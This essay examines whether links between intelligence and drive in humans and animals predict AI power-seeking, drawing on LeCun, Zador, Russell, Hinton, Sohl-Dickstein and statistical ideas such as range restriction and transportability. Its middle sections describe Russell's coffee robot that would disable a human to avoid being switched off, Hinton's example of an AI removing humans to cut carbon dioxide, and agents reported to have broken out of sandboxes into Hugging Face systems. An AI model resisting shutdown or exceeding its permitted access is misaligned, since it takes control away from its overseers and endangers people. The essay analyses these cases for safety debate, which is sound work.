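# Whether links between intelligence and drive in humans and animals are evidence about AI

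## The question, and the arguments that use people and animals as evidence

People who argue about whether very capable AI systems would try to take power often reason from the minds of humans and of animals such as apes and elephants. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, finds the comparison reassuring because, he says, the smartest people are not the ones who want to dominate everybody else. If being intelligent does not make humans want power, a machine could outdo them in every field and still have no interest in ruling them.

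In the interview published as TIME's *Yann LeCun*, from his years as chief AI scientist at Meta, LeCun said there was "no correlation between being intelligent and wanting to take over", and added that among humans the relationship is mostly the reverse. In a social media post covered in The Decoder's *'Apex species': Humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*, he argued that the cleverest person in a company does not automatically become the boss, and that engineers will design AI to resemble a brilliant employee who does not want the boss's job. He still held this view in LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, where he compared future AI systems to doctoral students who may well be smarter than the adviser who directs them.

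The fullest version is *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a short article that LeCun wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador for Scientific American in 2019. LeCun and Zador define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and argue that the goal has to come from somewhere else. In living things it came from natural selection, which favoured whatever helped an animal to survive and breed. Intelligence was one such adaptation, and they argue that, like horns, it does not by itself produce a wish to dominate. They suggest that humans confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate because humans descend from often violent primates among whom cleverness happened to be a route to status.

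If people had descended from elephants or orangutans, they might see the link between intelligence and dominance differently. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males live more loosely and fight for dominance, since only the strongest mate. Orangutans live mostly alone; females do not seek dominance, and males occasionally fight over females. LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. The elephants are stronger evidence for this than the orangutans, because male and female elephants presumably differ far less in intelligence than in their inclination to fight.

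The human half of the argument is weaker than it sounds. LeCun and Zador cite no measurements for it, and their sentence that people who seek power "are rarely the smartest among us" would be true even if intelligence and the wish for power were positively linked, because few people in any group are the very smartest. Unless the link is close to perfect, the top few on one trait will mostly differ from the top few on the other. LeCun also switches between claiming that there is no correlation and claiming that it is negative, and the second claim needs its own evidence.

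### The opposite inference

The alarming argument from the same evidence is that every known intelligent creature wants things, so an intelligent machine will too. This argument is easier to find in its opponents' paraphrases than in its supporters' own words. In TIME, LeCun attributes a similar argument to Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him and fears that AI may escape human control. LeCun says Hinton believes that a more intelligent entity "is going to want to take over the world".

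Hinton's recent statements come close to this argument, but they don't use animals as evidence. Egan (2026), in *Godfather of AI*, reported that he told CNN at a conference in August 2026 that as AI systems get smarter "we're going to see more and more complex intentions they have". This ties wanting to capability, but he explains the intentions by starting from the tasks that people assign. Mint's *AI could target humans to reduce carbon dioxide* relays his example of a system told to cut the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, which might work out that removing humans is an efficient way to do it. The headline of Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, includes his phrase that AI may "derive subgoals" that cause it to want to get rid of people. He does draw on animals when he argues that developers should build "maternal instincts" into AI, but this suggests he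 doesn't think such instincts come with intelligence.

A related argument uses animals as evidence about how powerful AI could be, not about what it would want. The philosopher Nick Bostrom said in a 2015 radio interview that humans have power over other animals because of their intelligence, and that machines more intelligent than humans could likewise have great power over humans. His example was the gorilla, whose fate depends on what people do. The essayist Mike Brock objects in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (2026) that the image of a helpless gorilla does not establish which properties of animals the speaker is attributing to software, or on what grounds. It is fair to ask the same about LeCun's use of orangutans.

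### Terms

Both arguments run together several things that ordinary speech calls "wanting".

Intelligence, in humans and animals, means how well a mind solves varied problems. A person who learns languages easily, repairs boilers and finds flaws in contracts has a lot of it. Capability means the same thing in an AI system, such as a model that can both write a working program and plan a rail journey. A drive is a standing motivation that an individual acts on without being told to, such as hunger, fear or curiosity. LeCun and Manyika illustrate curiosity with infants of about eight months who drop toy after toy from a highchair to watch them fall. Ambition is a drive towards large and distant goals, such as a town councillor's aim of becoming prime minister. Many people with strong drives have little ambition.

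Goal pursuit is persistent, organised action towards an outcome, whatever produces it. It can come from a drive, as when a hungry dog tries to open a bin, or from an instruction or a trained habit, as when a courier delivers a parcel. An instrumental goal is something pursued because it helps to reach another goal, as when someone saves for a car to get to work. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *An Important Note on Silicon Valley AI Models (LLMs)*, gives the examples of staying in operation, learning about the world and gaining control over it, because they help to reach almost any other goal.

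A trait correlation is a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two traits rise and fall together across a stated population. Height and weight, for example, are positively correlated among adults. The population has to be stated because LeCun uses two kinds of evidence. He compares individuals within one species when he discusses human leaders, and he compares species when he discusses orangutans and other apes. Correlations within a species and across species can differ in size and even in sign.

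The AI systems in dispute are mostly large language models, which developers build in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. The next word is uncertain, so the model learns to assign a probability to every possible word, which is manageable, as LeCun and Manyika explain, because the number of words is finite. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, a rule called the reward function scores the result, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. When a program learns chess, the score may come only at the end of the game, so the procedure has to work backwards to estimate how much each move contributed. With language models the process is usually simpler. The model produces many answers, people rate them, and the procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make highly rated answers more likely. If the answers are computer programs or mathematical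 proofs, a machine can check them instead. Developers choose the reward function for an AI system, while genes supply part of an animal's, which is why babies like sugar without being taught to.

### What the correlations are

In people, intelligence is weakly related to drive-like personality traits. *Personality and Intelligence* (Jeromy Anglim and colleagues, 2022) pooled results from more than 160,000 people and found that intelligence correlated at about 0.20 with openness, which includes curiosity about ideas, and at about -0.09 with neuroticism, the tendency to worry and low mood. For animals, *Linking Personality and Cognition* (Liam Dougherty and Lauren Guillette, 2018) combined studies of learning with studies of traits such as boldness, exploration and aggression. It found an average correlation that did not differ reliably from zero, because positive and negative results cancelled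 out.

A correlation of 0.20 means that one trait accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in the other. The small size of the correlation gives LeCun some support, but it doesn't support his stronger claim that the link is negative. Openness is also very different from the wish to dominate.

### Russell's coffee robot

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, answered LeCun and Zador in a public comment thread in September 2019 with an argument that relies on neither drives nor animals. He described a toy decision problem in which a machine gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human may switch the machine off before it finishes, but the machine can press a button that switches off the human first.

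Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the human intervenes with probability p. The machine's expected value is 1 if it presses the button and 1 - p if it doesn't, so pressing is better whenever p is above zero. Russell stressed that he had not assumed any hatred, desire for power or survival instinct. Avoiding the off switch is an instrumental goal that follows from the goal of getting the coffee.

LeCun first replied that the reason for self-preservation disappears once the coffee has arrived. That is correct in the toy problem, where the machine has nothing to gain after delivery, but it does not help with a goal that has no end point, such as making as much money as possible on the stock market, which another participant had already raised. His main reply was that only an astonishingly foolish designer would leave out a term that penalises harm to people. In the arithmetic above, a penalty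 of size c makes pressing worth 1 - c, so the machine leaves the button alone as long as c is larger than p. The safeguard therefore works if the designer has thought of the harm and made the penalty large enough. Russell doubted that designers can do this in advance for everything that matters. He pointed to Facebook, which selected content to maximise clicks for years and then had to stop. LeCun took the same episode as evidence that people notice bad objectives and correct them.

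Zador objected that killing humans is a poor strategy for any robot that is not all-powerful, because humans retaliate. This amounts to raising the penalty for pressing the button, and Russell answered that he had described the best action in the problem as he had defined it. Bengio, who was moderating, thought the disagreement was essentially about whether people can make the objective they write match the one they mean. He thought LeCun and Zador seemed content with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, while Russell did not, given the consequences of failure.

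In one reply, LeCun wrote that instrumental goals are much weaker drives of behaviour than hardwired ones, since otherwise orangutans would show domination behaviour too. Zador similarly wrote that killing other creatures, a solution humans tend to default to, is not particularly common in the natural world. Neither remark settles much. An ape that lives alone and eats fruit has little to gain from controlling other apes, so even one that calculated perfectly might not try. Zador's observation has the same limit, since few animals can remove an obstacle without effort or risk. In a machine, the hardwired goals would be the objectives its designers put in, which LeCun expected to include safeguards. But in Russell's problem the only hardwired objective is to fetch the coffee, and avoiding being switched off serves it, so the two goals never compete.

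When the thread took place, LeCun could still write that essentially no AI system was autonomous. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. His diagnosis is compatible with Russell's. If LeCun is right, an instruction was enough to make the agents pursue a goal in a way that ended in a break-in, and there was no drive to detect.

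It is less clear how far the coffee robot example generalises. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (2026), the blogger Arepo, who claims no expertise in the field, argues that the broader thesis, that agents with almost any goal will converge on seeking survival and control, is too vaguely defined to have made real predictions. This objection doesn't affect the toy problem, whose result is arithmetic, but it applies to the step from there to a trained language model, which may not be maximising anything as well defined as a count of coffees.

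### The objection

Both sides' use of people and animals invites a more basic complaint, which is that evolved minds are the wrong sample. Written out as steps, it runs:

1. Evolution gave every member of a species strong drives, so drive varies little within the species.
2. Drives came before intelligence: animals were seeking food and fleeing danger long before any of them could reason.
3. The training of AI systems shares neither feature.
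4. Data on evolved minds therefore mislead about AI.

People have stated parts of this argument, but no one is known to have made all of it. LeCun and Zador come closest to the first half of premise 1 when they write in Scientific American that the goals of survival and propagation are hardwired "in the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms". They do not add that drives vary little. According to The Decoder, LeCun holds that the drive to dominate differs from person to person, and his argument about leaders depends on that difference. Premise 1 is therefore easier to believe of hunger and fear than of ambition. The phrase about the simplest organisms implies premise 2, but LeCun and Zador draw no conclusion from the order of events.

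They do state the part of premise 3 that concerns drives: AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct. The AI researchers Andrej Karpathy and Eric Drexler also contrast evolution with training. Others doubt that the two differ so sharply. In *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, a conversation with Mounk, the writer Robert Wright discussed why training a language model resembles evolution as much as it resembles learning. Bengio's worry is a different reason to doubt the premise. In the passage that Talking Points Memo quoted, he notes that self-preservation is everywhere in human writing, so a model that learns by imitating that writing may pick it up without having evolved.

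Premise 4 is stronger than the rest of the argument supports. The word "mislead" suggests that data from the wrong sample point the wrong way, but they may just be uninformative. Even if they are only uninformative, that weakens the arguments on both sides.

LeCun's reassurance may not extend to machines, even if humans show no link between intelligence and the wish for power. If nearly everyone has strong drives, a study of people compares the strongly driven with the slightly more strongly driven. A correlation measured over such a narrow range is usually small, whatever the underlying relation (statisticians call this range restriction). Finding no link among humans would then be little evidence about machines, whose drives might range from none to a great many. LeCun's use of orangutans as a guide to AI also conflicts with his argument that evolution's products are a poor guide to AI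 because AI did not evolve.

The argument that AI will have drives because intelligent creatures do is no stronger. Every intelligent creature wants things, but so does every unintelligent one; a flatworm looks for food. All of them evolved, and evolution produced drives before intelligence, so intelligence may have nothing to do with why they want things.

Animals can still serve as evidence in one way. If someone claims that intelligence always brings a wish to dominate, a single intelligent species without that wish refutes the claim, however the species came about. Orangutans can be that counterexample. But they show only that such a mind is possible, and LeCun's argument requires that developers will actually produce one. The objection doesn't affect Russell's argument, which never relied on evidence from people or animals.

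## When a correlation in one population says something about another

People who call evolved minds the wrong sample are objecting to using a correlation measured or guessed in one population to draw conclusions about another. Whether that works depends partly on arithmetic and partly on what made the two traits vary together.

### Two meanings of "independent"

In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (May 2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compared language models to forklifts, which let a weak person lift more than a champion weightlifter. He argued that a model trained mostly to continue text could supply intelligence to its users without having goals of its own. In the forum discussion under the post, he said that intelligence and agency are independent. Agency there meant roughly the same as goal pursuit, which is acting on goals and carrying out plans.

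A commenter replied that Barak's claim is true if it means logical independence but false if it means statistical independence. Two traits are logically independent if an individual could, without contradiction, have a lot of one and little of the other. They are statistically independent if knowing how much an individual has of one doesn't help you predict how much it has of the other. Height and weight are independent only in the logical sense. A person can be tall and light, but tall people are usually heavier.

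Each side in the argument about AI tends to establish one kind of claim, logical or statistical, and then rely on the other. LeCun's example of orangutans shows that intelligence and drive are logically independent, but his forecast about AI needs more than that. His opponents make the opposite mistake if they go from "intelligent creatures generally want things" to "an intelligent machine must want things". A strong correlation allows exceptions, and a designer may be trying to build one.

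### What gets counted

Another participant asked where social insects would go on a graph of intelligence against agency. Insects vastly outnumber cleverer animals. If each insect is one point on the graph, and insects busily pursue goals with very little individual intelligence, they make up most of the points and the correlation comes out negative.

The first commenter answered that head counts didn't matter, and that anyone who insisted on them would have to count rocks, which are numerous and have no intelligence or agency. On a plot of intelligence against agency, all living creatures would then form a cluster above and to the right of the rocks, making the correlation positive. The other participant agreed that it would be positive but warned against learning anything from it, since a correlation produced by two clusters is misleading.

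Suppose half the objects in a collection are rocks that score 0 on two traits. The other half are creatures that average 5 on both, with a standard deviation (SD, the typical distance from the average) of 1, and among the creatures the two traits are unrelated. The correlation across the whole collection is 0.93, and all of it comes from the gap between creatures and rocks.

Clusters can also hide a correlation. For example, intelligence and drive could correlate at 0.6 within each of two equally numerous species. If one species is more intelligent by 1.55 SDs and the other is more driven by the same amount, the correlation across the two species combined is zero. A weaker form of this effect may apply to the Asian elephants that LeCun and Zador describe, whose males fight for dominance while the females do not. If the sexes are equally intelligent but differ by two SDs in their wish to dominate,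 a correlation of 0.6 within each sex becomes 0.42 in the whole herd.

The participants also disagreed about what one point on the graph should represent. Ant colonies go to war, keep livestock and choose between nest sites, and the insects' advocate cited research that attributes this to coordination among ants rather than to clever individuals. A colony counted as one creature might score well on both traits. The first commenter thought that even single ants were fairly agentic and fairly intelligent. The other defined agency broadly enough to include two thermostats competing for control.

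So a correlation always depends on which things you count and how you weight them. The first commenter's rule was to weight minds by how plausible they are and how hard they would be to construct. That rule gives the right population for forecasting AI, because the question is about the systems developers are likely to build. Nobody has a random sample of those systems, and humans and insects don't provide one.

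### A survey that pooled animals, people, companies and AI models

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, meaning that their behaviour serves one goal less consistently. He tried to get data on this by asking his friends. If the pattern holds for AI, a very capable system is less likely to pursue a wrong goal single-mindedly, in the way many warnings about AI describe.

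Four people drew up lists of machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and human institutions, 60 entities in all. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. All the raters held or were working towards a PhD and had done research in neuroscience or machine learning. One of the intelligence raters had also written the list of organisms, so 14 people took part. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that reprints the survey beside direct tests of AI models, gives the number as 15.

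Sohl-Dickstein told the raters judging intelligence to consider an entity's capability and ignore how well the entity uses it. The coherence question had three versions: how well a single fixed objective explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity is from being a "hot mess of self-undermining behavior". He did not tell the raters his hypothesis, shuffled the starting order for each of them, and asked each about only one of the two traits. One person had listed fictional characters among the humans. Sohl-Dickstein decided before any ranking began to analyse these characters separately, and he left them out of the published results because their rankings were too noisy to interpret.

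He averaged the rankings and found the same pattern among living creatures, among organisations and among machine learning models. Entities that one group of raters ranked higher for intelligence were ranked lower for coherence by the other group. The three categories did not lie on one line, and the models were rated far less coherent than living creatures of the same rated intelligence. At least one rater had ranked every organisation above every individual human, because organisations consist of humans and the rater saw no better way to compare them.

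Sohl-Dickstein called this survey a pilot, described its results as suggestive rather than definitive, and listed several of its weaknesses. The raters agreed well about intelligence but very poorly about coherence, so they may have been answering different questions. A crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone but look less so, because people understand fewer of the crow's reasons. The survey also measures impressions, so it shows that people who think about brains and AI see cleverer things as messier, not that cleverer things are messier.

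Part of the trouble with coherence is the wording. In the discussion under *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), a critique of the follow-up paper, one commenter argued that the first two phrasings suggest something that wants one well-defined thing, while the third is about parts that work against each other. A thermostat fits the first two perfectly, while a person with forty compatible interests fits them badly but fits the third well. Neither notion is the same as drive, since a thermostat is highly coherent but has no drive.

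The choice of entities could also have created some of the pattern. Intelligence and coherence both help an organisation become notable, and only notable organisations get onto a list of well-known institutions. A famous organisation that lacks intelligence is probably coherent, or it would not be famous, so the two traits look negatively correlated within the list. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, illustrate it with two independent coin tosses. Once someone reports that at least one coin shows tails, the tosses are no longer independent, because if the first shows heads, the second must show tails.

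The same effect could explain LeCun's impression that ambitious people are rarely the cleverest. Suppose one person in ten is very clever, one in ten is very ambitious, and the traits are unrelated, but the public hears only of people who have at least one of them. Then one in ten of the clever people the public knows is ambitious, compared with all of the others it knows. Someone judging only from public figures would wrongly conclude that cleverness and ambition tend not to go together.

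The essayist Gwern thought these problems didn't matter, because the argument would fail even if the ranking were accurate. In a comment on the survey, he restated the argument from the viewpoint of amoebas, who worry that humans might wipe them out, observe that smarter creatures are less coherent, and conclude that humans are no great danger. But people kill amoebas all the time with soap and bleach, usually without noticing. The raters put the US Congress near the bottom for coherence, and it still passes laws that bind everybody. In Gwern's view, an argument from low coherence has to show that incoherence grows fast enough to cancel the growth in power, and the survey measures neither rate.

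Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability grows tenfold while that fraction falls from 0.8 to 0.4, effective capability still grows fivefold. So even if intelligence and coherence really are negatively correlated, smarter systems could still be much better at getting what they are after.

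### How a trait can vary less without lowering the correlation

According to the range restriction objection, drives vary little among humans, which makes the human correlation misleadingly small. Whether drives vary little is an empirical question. Even if they do, a simple model shows that this makes the correlation misleadingly small only when the variation is limited in certain ways.

Let I stand for intelligence and e for everything else that affects drive, such as upbringing, hormones and luck. Both have an SD of 1 and they are unrelated to each other. Drive is then

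D = 0.6 I + 0.8 e

and its SD is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. The correlation between intelligence and drive is the size of the shared part divided by the SD of drive, 0.6 / 1 = 0.6. Three changes make drive vary less:

| Change | Drive | SD of drive | Correlation with intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 I + 0.8 e | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Halve the part unrelated to intelligence | 0.6 I + 0.4 e | 0.72 | 0.83 |
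| Cut the shared part to a quarter | 0.15 I + 0.8 e | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Cut both parts to a quarter | 0.15 I + 0.2 e | 0.25 | 0.60 |

In the second row, evolution might have removed genetic variants that affected drive but not intelligence. Individuals become more alike in drive, and more of the remaining difference comes from intelligence, so the correlation rises. In the third row, drive depends less on intelligence, as it would if hunger worked the same way in clever and dull animals. The correlation falls sharply, although drive varies more than in the second row. In the last row, drive varies least of all, but the correlation hasn't changed because it doesn't depend on the scale of the traits.

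Measurement error in real studies changes the last case. Suppose a questionnaire measures drive with random error of SD 0.5. Before any shrinking, the observed correlation is 0.6 / √(1 + 0.25), about 0.54. After both parts shrink fourfold, people differ much less but the error stays the same size, so the observed correlation falls to 0.15 / √(0.0625 + 0.25), about 0.27, even though the true correlation is still 0.6.

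If drive varies little because intelligence has lost its influence on it, the correlation between the two is lower, but if evolution mainly removed the other influences, the correlation is higher. If differences in drive have instead become hard to measure, the observed correlation is lower. Anyone who objects that drive varies little has to say which of these evolution did.

### Range restriction

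Range restriction in the strict sense means observing only a slice of the population, while the relation between the traits stays the same. A university that admits only applicants with high test scores will find that test scores barely predict grades among its students, because it never sees how the rejected applicants would have done.

If R is the correlation in the full population, and u is the SD of the selected trait inside the slice divided by its SD in the full population, the correlation inside the slice is

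r = R u / √(1 − R² + R² u²)

With R = 0.6 and u = 0.25, the numerator is 0.15 and the denominator is √(0.64 + 0.0225), about 0.81, so r is about 0.18, as in the third row of the table. The correlation is this low because, among people whose intelligence has an SD of 0.25, the shared part of drive, 0.6 I, has an SD of only 0.15, while the rest of drive still has an SD of 0.8. The formula also works if people are selected for a narrow range of drive and intelligence is the other trait. Whenever the two traits are correlated, narrowing the range of one also narrows the other a little (see the chapter *Direct Selection*).

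The standard conditions for the formula are that the relation between the traits is a straight line, that the scatter around the line is equally wide everywhere, and that selection works on one trait alone. Gross (1982), in *Relaxing the Assumptions Underlying Corrections for Restriction of Range*, showed that the formula can also hold for some curved and uneven relations, so the first two conditions are not strictly necessary. The condition on selection is the bigger problem in practice. Le and Schmidt (2006), writing about employment and education, say that direct selection on a single trait is rare and that restriction is almost always indirect. Employers hire on interviews, references and experience, which are related to the test score but distinct from it.

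If predators eat the timid animals in one generation, the survivors are a selected part of that generation, much like admitted students, and the range-restriction formula roughly applies to them. Over many generations, though, the genes behind timidity become rare, and the population changes in one of the ways set out in the table. Each of these changes has its own effect on the correlation, and the formula describes only some of those effects.

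Researchers usually run the formula backwards, to estimate the full-range correlation from the restricted one. In the form that Quantargo's *range.correction*, a help page for statistical software, sets out, with S for the full SD and s for the restricted one,

R = (r S/s) / √(1 − r² + r² S²/s²)

The study of more than 160,000 people found a correlation of 0.20 between intelligence and openness. If human openness covered only a quarter of some wider range, the corrected correlation would be 0.63. Under the same assumption, the correlation of −0.09 with neuroticism would become −0.34. The correction makes correlations stronger, but it never changes their sign, and it leaves zero at zero. If LeCun is right that the human correlation between intelligence and the wish to dominate is exactly zero, the corrected correlation is also zero, which doesn't support his critics, and if he is right that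 it is negative, the correction strengthens his case. The correction also widens the margin of error, so a study that found zero, give or take 0.05, would be consistent with anything between about −0.20 and 0.20 across the full range.

The figure of a quarter was hypothetical, because nobody knows the real one. An employer can look up the scores of all its applicants, including those it rejected, but no such records exist for minds in general, and u has no value without an agreed wider population. Using the formula for AI also means extending a straight line from humans, who all have hunger, fear and a social life, to systems that may have none of these. No choice of u makes that extrapolation safe.

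### What makes traits correlate

The arithmetic treats the 0.6 in the model as given. In living populations, several quite different processes could have produced it, and a correlation carries over to AI only if the process that produced it also operates in AI.

The most obvious cause of such a correlation is shared genes. Many genes affect more than one trait, so individuals who inherit a certain variant may be a little more curious and a little better at learning. Language models have a rough counterpart. They use the same parameters for everything they do, so training that improves one behaviour can shift others. But the genes that link two traits in humans aren't evidence about which behaviours will be linked in a model, since the model has none of those genes.

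Differences in general health can make traits correlate even if they share no genes. Poor nutrition or illness in childhood can leave a person both slower to learn and less energetic, and a population with unequal health will then show a positive correlation between learning speed and energy. AI models also differ in something like overall quality. A model trained with more computing power, cleaner data and fewer bugs is likely to be better at most things. This is a reason to expect different abilities to correlate across models, but not to expect a poorly trained model to have less drive.

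People also choose partners who resemble them, and they match one trait with another as well as like with like. *The Genetic Correlation between Height and IQ* found, among 7,905 people from 2,936 families, that more intelligent women tended to have taller husbands (a correlation of 0.18) and more intelligent men tended to have taller wives (0.11). Children of such couples inherit variants for height from one parent and for intelligence from the other, so the two traits become correlated in the next generation even if no single gene affects both.

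When people with one trait tend to have children with people who have another, the genetic variants for the two traits become linked. At first the link is between the variants a child inherits from its mother and those it inherits from its father. *Interpreting population- and family-based genome-wide association studies in the presence of confounding* explains that the shuffling of chromosomes over later generations then moves the linked variants onto the same chromosome. *The genetic basis of major depressive disorder* describes a test for such mating. Under random mating, the risk variants on one chromosome carry no information about those on another, so researchers can check whether the number of risk variants on odd-numbered chromosomes predicts the number on even-numbered ones. The same review reports that a few generations of nonrandom mating are enough to inflate the apparent genetic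 overlap between disorders.

*Non-random mating patterns within and across education and mental and somatic health* found that partners resembled each other almost as much across different mental health conditions (median correlation 0.13) as for the same condition (0.14). People seem to pair up more by general mental health than by particular diagnosis. Their children can then inherit genetic risks for several conditions at once, although different genes contribute to each.

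AI models do not choose partners. The closest equivalent is when developers merge two models or train one on the output of another, as they sometimes do. If they always combined a very capable model with a very persistent one, the two traits could end up correlated. But that would depend on the developers' choices, and data on human couples are not evidence about those choices. So if a human correlation between intelligence and some drive came mainly from who marries whom, it would not be evidence about AI, however large and well measured it was.

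Natural selection can link traits by favouring a combination. Brains use a lot of energy, and an animal that is clever but too listless to use its cleverness spends that energy without benefit. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that his raters may have seen living creatures as more coherent than AI models of similar intelligence because evolution lets an increase in intelligence persist only if individuals use it to survive and reproduce. In a footnote he warned against taking the idea too far, because evolution does not strictly optimise anything. Peacocks' tails and the oversized claws of male fiddler crabs can spread even though the species would be better off without them. AI developers also select, by discarding models that perform badly, but they need not select for the same combinations.

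The last process is causation, where either trait could produce the other. A curious child explores more, practises more and ends up better at solving problems. A child who solves problems easily succeeds at large ambitions and may come to have more of them. The second direction is most likely to have a counterpart in AI, because part of it doesn't depend on biology. Whatever its goal, a more capable agent can see and use more of the intermediate steps that would help. The robot in Russell's coffee problem has no reason to press the button that stops the human unless it can work out what the button does.

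This last link holds only if the agent has a goal. Genes and upbringing guarantee that humans do, so intelligence and the pursuit of intermediate goals can go together across a whole human population without anyone noticing the condition. With an AI, we have to check whether it has a goal.

### Carrying a finding across

The computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim developed a formal theory of transportability, which covers when a finding from one population holds in another. They observe that the literature on generalising from studies consists mostly of "threats", lists of things that could go wrong, and rarely states the assumptions under which generalising would be right. In their words, researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because listing threats makes them look careful and stating an assumption opens them to attack. "AI did not evolve" is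 a fair threat of this kind, but it does not identify which part of the human finding depends on evolution.

Their opening example is a medical trial. Researchers in Los Angeles measure the effect of a treatment in every age group and want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at a given age is the same in both cities, the answer is to take the effects from Los Angeles and weight them by New York's ages:

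P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z), summed over ages z

Here "do(x)" means that researchers assigned the treatment instead of letting people choose it, and the star marks New York. Suppose the treatment cures an extra 20 per cent of younger patients and an extra 40 per cent of older ones. The overall effect is 25 per cent in Los Angeles if a quarter of the people there are older, and 30 per cent in New York if half are older.

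Pearl and Bareinboim then suppose that the studies did not record age, only how well people speak the language, which tends to improve with age, and that scores differ between New York and Los Angeles. If they differ because New Yorkers are older, the researchers have to adjust the result. If the two cities have the same ages and New Yorkers learn the language sooner, the researchers should carry the result over unchanged, because language skill does not change the treatment's effect. The recorded data can look identical in both cases, so the correct answer depends on why the populations differ. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability is a causal matter and not a statistical one.

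To keep track of this, they draw a diagram of what causes what and mark each variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. Leaving a variable unmarked is a claim that its mechanism is the same in both. If every variable is marked, there is no reason to think that the populations share any mechanism, and findings from one can't be used to draw conclusions about the other.

A diagram that marks where humans and language models differ would need a marker on nearly everything that gives humans their drives. Language models have no hormones, genes or childhood, and in AI training the reward function fills some of their role. Someone who holds that nothing carries over from humans to AI is claiming that every part of the diagram needs a marker, including the step from "has a goal and can plan" to "pursues useful intermediate goals". That is hard to believe, because the step follows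 from the structure of tasks. LeCun's reassurance needs the opposite kind of assumption, that whatever keeps the link between intelligence and dominance weak in humans is also at work in machines. LeCun and Zador attribute dominance to testosterone, which machines lack, but that does not rule out other causes of the behaviour.

The human evidence is also a weaker starting point than the Los Angeles trial. Pearl and Bareinboim's formulas carry over the effects of treatments that researchers assigned, and nobody has assigned intelligence to people at random. A correlation of 0.20 between intelligence and openness reflects shared genes, health, mating patterns and effects of one trait on the other, in unknown proportions, and only some of these could apply to AI.

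Another difficulty is what the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries*, his book on extrapolation in biology and social science. To justify applying a result from one population to another, we have to know that the two are alike in the ways that matter. But if we knew that much about the target, we could probably have studied it directly, without the first population. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* applies the book to language models and suggests that many of the puzzles in research on them are questions about the limits of extrapolation.

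Steel's solution is to trace the process in the population that is easy to study, then compare the two populations only at the stages where they are likely to differ. Suppose rats absorb a chemical and convert it into a breakdown product, which damages liver cells and causes cancer. Without knowing everything about the human liver, a toxicologist can check whether the same product turns up in human tissue and damages it in the same way. If it does, the earlier stages matter much less.

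The same approach would use humans and animals as a source of possible processes for AI, and would ignore the size of their correlations. Humans suggest one process, in which a capable agent with a lasting goal comes to seek money, allies and protection from interference. AI is most likely to differ from humans in whether it has a lasting goal, so that is what to examine in AI systems. The circle is less of a problem here than in medicine, because researchers can run thousands of trials on a model and change its training, which nobody may do to a person. But the easier it is to examine AI systems directly, the less researchers need the correlation in humans.

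## Whether evolution left little variation in drive

The objection's first premise is that drive varies little within a species because evolution gave every member strong drives. There is a good argument for this, but it is about whether every member has a given drive, and the objection depends on every member having about the same amount of it.

### Why everyone might share the same drives

The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides helped found evolutionary psychology, which explains the mind in terms of the problems human ancestors had to solve. In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) asked how there can be one human nature when almost every person has a unique set of genes.

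Their answer is based on sexual reproduction, which shuffles the parents' genes at random. A complicated mechanism, such as an eye or whatever makes a hungry animal look for food, needs many genes. If those genes differed from person to person, children would usually inherit an incomplete set. Suppose a mechanism needs 20 genes. If a child has an even chance of getting the right version of each, the chance of getting all 20 is about one in a million. If the right versions are common enough to raise the chance for each gene to 90 per cent, about 12 children in 100 get the full set, and at 99 per cent about 82 do. A complex mechanism can therefore work reliably only if nearly everybody carries nearly all the genes for it.

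Tooby and Cosmides compare this to a car engine. A radical change to one part stops the engine unless the engineers redesign the other parts to match. A part that works slightly better or worse doesn't stop it, and the colour of the radiator hose makes no difference. They expect human minds to vary as stomachs do, which all differ in size and shape but share the same basic design.

Natural selection also uses up the variation it works on. A gene with two versions adds variation to a trait in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the share of one version in the population. That product is 0.25 when the versions are equally common and 0.0099 when the better one reaches 99 per cent, a fall of about 96 per cent in the variation from that gene.

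This explains why a trait can depend entirely on genes and still have a heritability of zero. Heritability is the share of the differences in a trait, in a given population, that comes from genetic differences. Tooby and Cosmides use the number of legs as their example. Genes make humans grow two legs, but virtually everyone is born with two, so there are no genetic differences to measure. Genes also produce ten fingers, and an adult with nine has probably had an accident. A low heritability for hunger would therefore not show that hunger is learned. Tooby and Cosmides go further and treat a high heritability as a sign that the differences in a trait are not adaptations.

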